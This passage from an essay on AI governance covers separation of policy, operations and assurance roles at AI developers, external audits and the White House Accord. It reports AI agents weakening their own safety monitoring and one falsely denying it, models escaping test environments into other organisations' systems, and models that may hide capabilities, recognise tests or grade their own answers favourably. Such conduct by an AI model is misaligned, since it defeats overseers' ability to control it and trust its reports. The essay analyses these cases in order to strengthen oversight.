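Anthropic's external reviews of Risk Reports cover the reports' substance, and the company sets high standards for choosing reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see the report almost unredacted and can publish their disagreements, which can embarrass the company, but they cannot stop a release. They receive the report after executives have approved it, within a week of the board receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have the external review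 finished before the board and the trust see the report.

The policy requires this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need, although the trust can also request one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused the pace of AI progress to double. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test requires overall progress to speed up. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI tools only restore the earlier pace, the test is not met, even though the tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been.

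Anthropic has a fair reason for this wording, since it wants the threshold to capture a runaway acceleration. But the wording also helps determine when outsiders must check Anthropic's work. The two executives who propose the definition also approve the assessment of whether a model meets it.

The policy also suits the test of normalisation suggested earlier, which compares an organisation's current limits with those it first approved. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise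 to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may well be true, but commercial pressure would also give a company reason to favour this argument.

Another revision, in April 2026, gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July the company narrowed the group that must see the full Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic publishes each change with a reason, so these revisions differ from the unnoticed drift that Vaughan found at NASA. Still, someone who compared version 3.4 only with version 3.3 would not notice that the original promise to pause had gone.

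Internal use is harder for outsiders to follow. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring of how staff and agents use the models, and tools that block some actions. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model in the meantime. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The decision shows that the policy role can restrain a company without outside compulsion. It also makes checks on internal use more important, because the newest models may spend longer inside the company before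 anyone else can test them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In a later revision of the internal audit paper, Schuett described OpenAI's Preparedness team as responsible only for catastrophic risks and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with ethics principles. Neither company seemed to have anyone whose job was to check whether its risk management worked.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave a larger role to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders. The group oversaw how the company designed and followed the framework, judged whether safeguards were adequate and recommended whether to release a model. The chief executive, or someone they chose, made the final decision, which a board committee could review and the board could reverse. The same group therefore helped set policy, advised on decisions made under it and monitored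 compliance, and OpenAI's leaders chose its members.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval of its plans for responding to dangerous capabilities to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. A council can be a useful check, but outsiders can't tell from its name whether its members also lead the research it reviews.

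The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part in the final decision on release. Their involvement alone is not role collapse, because someone has to weigh the risks against the benefits and answer for the result. Roles collapse when the person who decides also controls the evidence or can overrule whoever checks it. Who signs the release therefore matters less than who appoints the head of the evaluation team and whether the head can go to the board without permission.

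### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. These are close to what Schuett proposed, with an internal team that checks the controls and reports to a board committee.

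The accord itself had no dates. In December 2026 Reuters reported the first ones in a story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Layer | Closest role | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use | Operations | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
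| An internal team that checks the controls | Assurance | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Assurance | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Oversight of the other layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of the layers establishes who decides how much risk is acceptable. The timing is also awkward, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. If they helped to write the standards, they would then be auditing their own work, so they would do better to spend that month finding out which logs and models they can see.

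The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the system will resemble Gujarat's old pollution audits, which produced many false reports. Auditors could face even more pressure to be lenient in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that worked equally for all six companies and lost one over a harsh report would lose a sixth of this business. Six large companies could easily afford Gujarat's remedy, which was to assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. But even a neutral auditor can only check what someone has defined and recorded. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way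 to measure it, while experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe.

### Two disclosures from October 2026

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

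In these cases, a system in the operations role changed a control that belonged to assurance, without approval from anyone in the policy role. A person might similarly switch off an audit log because it slowed down a job the boss wanted finished. The motive matters for predicting what else the agents might do, but whatever the motive, the first remedy is to restrict agents' access so that they cannot change the systems that monitor them, however broadly they read their instructions.

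The other disclosure concerned a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. It took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test. The institute investigated and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

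Neither the institute nor Anthropic was a fully independent investigator. The institute had chosen the test settings, including the internet access, that helped make the incident possible. Different staff may have investigated, but they would still have been reporting on their employer. Anthropic had not run the test, but it had built the model and had a commercial interest in how the public understood the incident.

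Two investigations are still better than one because the investigators' interests partly conflict. The institute looks better if the model was at fault, and Anthropic looks better if the test was badly contained. This arrangement resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates. It makes Anthropic's harsh description of its own model more believable, since that description goes against Anthropic's interest. The conflict doesn't help on questions where both would prefer the same answer, such as whether anyone came to harm. A third body with access to the full logs would judge those questions better.

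The accord's language on models that access systems in unintended ways followed several disclosures of such incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. When a company admits something embarrassing, outsiders can be fairly confident that it happened, but they can't tell from such admissions how often it happens. For example, if two developers each have 40 incidents a year, one might monitor its agents well and find and publish 30, while the other finds and publishes five. The second would look six times safer only because it detected fewer of its incidents.

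Favourable results that a company reports about itself need more caution. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build a method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would match or beat the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, with an automated system. The company set the target, built the system, ran the comparison and declared success. However, it fixed the standard in advance and compared its system with outsiders who had a financial reason to find faults. An external reviewer could make the result much more convincing by judging the severity of a sample of findings from both sides without knowing which side had found them.

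Company policies are even weaker evidence of what happens in practice. They are useful mainly because outsiders can hold a company to them. For example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days late in the first year of its policy, which would have meant little without a published deadline.

### When AI models fill the roles

Developers are giving parts of all three roles to models as well as people. Agents already configure and run other systems. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Its August Risk Report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude.

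That review may be useful, since a model can read a long document closely and point out gaps in the argument, but it is poor evidence that the conclusion is right. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. If either is true, one would expect a favourable review from the model whether or not it is safe. In its policy, Anthropic expects that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider carefully whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

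A reviewing model can be biased without being deceptive. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared the grades given by nine language models with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers higher than the quality justified. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family, so having a company's smaller model check its larger one may not remove the bias.

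Some of this preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming problems with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were more often correct. But when stronger models were wrong, they were also more likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Having models reason at length before grading reduced this problem. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so they show that the bias can occur but give little evidence of its size today.

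A bias of this kind is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and both the model itself and a different model grade them. Both graders accept all 900 correct answers. If the first model accepts 60 of its own wrong answers, 94% of its grades are correct. If the other model accepts only 30 of them, 97% of its grades are correct. The averages differ by just three percentage points, but the model grading itself accepts twice as many wrong answers.

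Replacing people with models also changes what independence means. Much of the theory behind separate roles depends on salaries, bonuses and careers, which a model doesn't have. The nearest equivalents are technical:

| What makes two people independent | Nearest equivalent for two models |
|---|---|
| Different managers and bonuses | Different training rewards and instructions |
| Different experience | Different developers and training data |
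| Separate access to the evidence | Logs that the first model can't edit or select |
| Freedom to report bad news | A direct route from the checking model to a person who can stop the work |

Some of these are easier to arrange for models than for people. An organisation can tell one model to argue for a release and another to argue against it, with little effort and without causing resentment between colleagues. Models trained on different data are harder to get, because few developers build the strongest models and a company may not want a competitor's model reading its research. A model's explanation of its own decision also may not reflect how it made that decision, as described earlier.

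Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (October 2026), a design for companies that run many AI agents, proposes that whoever writes a policy may not audit it over the same scope. An agent can propose an action but can't authorise it. A separate layer decides whether the rules allow the action, another issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies it before anything happens. The design is conceptual. Goujon "reports no empirical result" and presents the performance figures as targets.

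The design itself ensures that every action that passes a checkpoint carries a verified authorisation, but only if there is a working checkpoint on every path an agent could take and nobody has tampered with the keys. A company would most need to test these assumptions, because OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring itself.

The rule would forbid some current arrangements, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both helping to write the policy and investigating whether staff have broken it. It is less clear what the rule forbids for models. If one copy of a model writes the monitoring rules and another copy audits them, the logs will show two agents with different names, but the roles will be barely separate. The rule would be more useful if it treated all copies of a model, and perhaps all models from one family, as a single author.

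A developer could test how much the choice of reviewer matters by planting the same 100 faults in the logs of its agents' work and giving the logs to a copy of the model that did the work, a model from another developer, and a person with the usual time and tools. If the copy missed 40 faults and the other developer's model missed 20, the developer would have a good reason to pay for the outside model. If both missed the same 20, it would need to check whether the person caught them.
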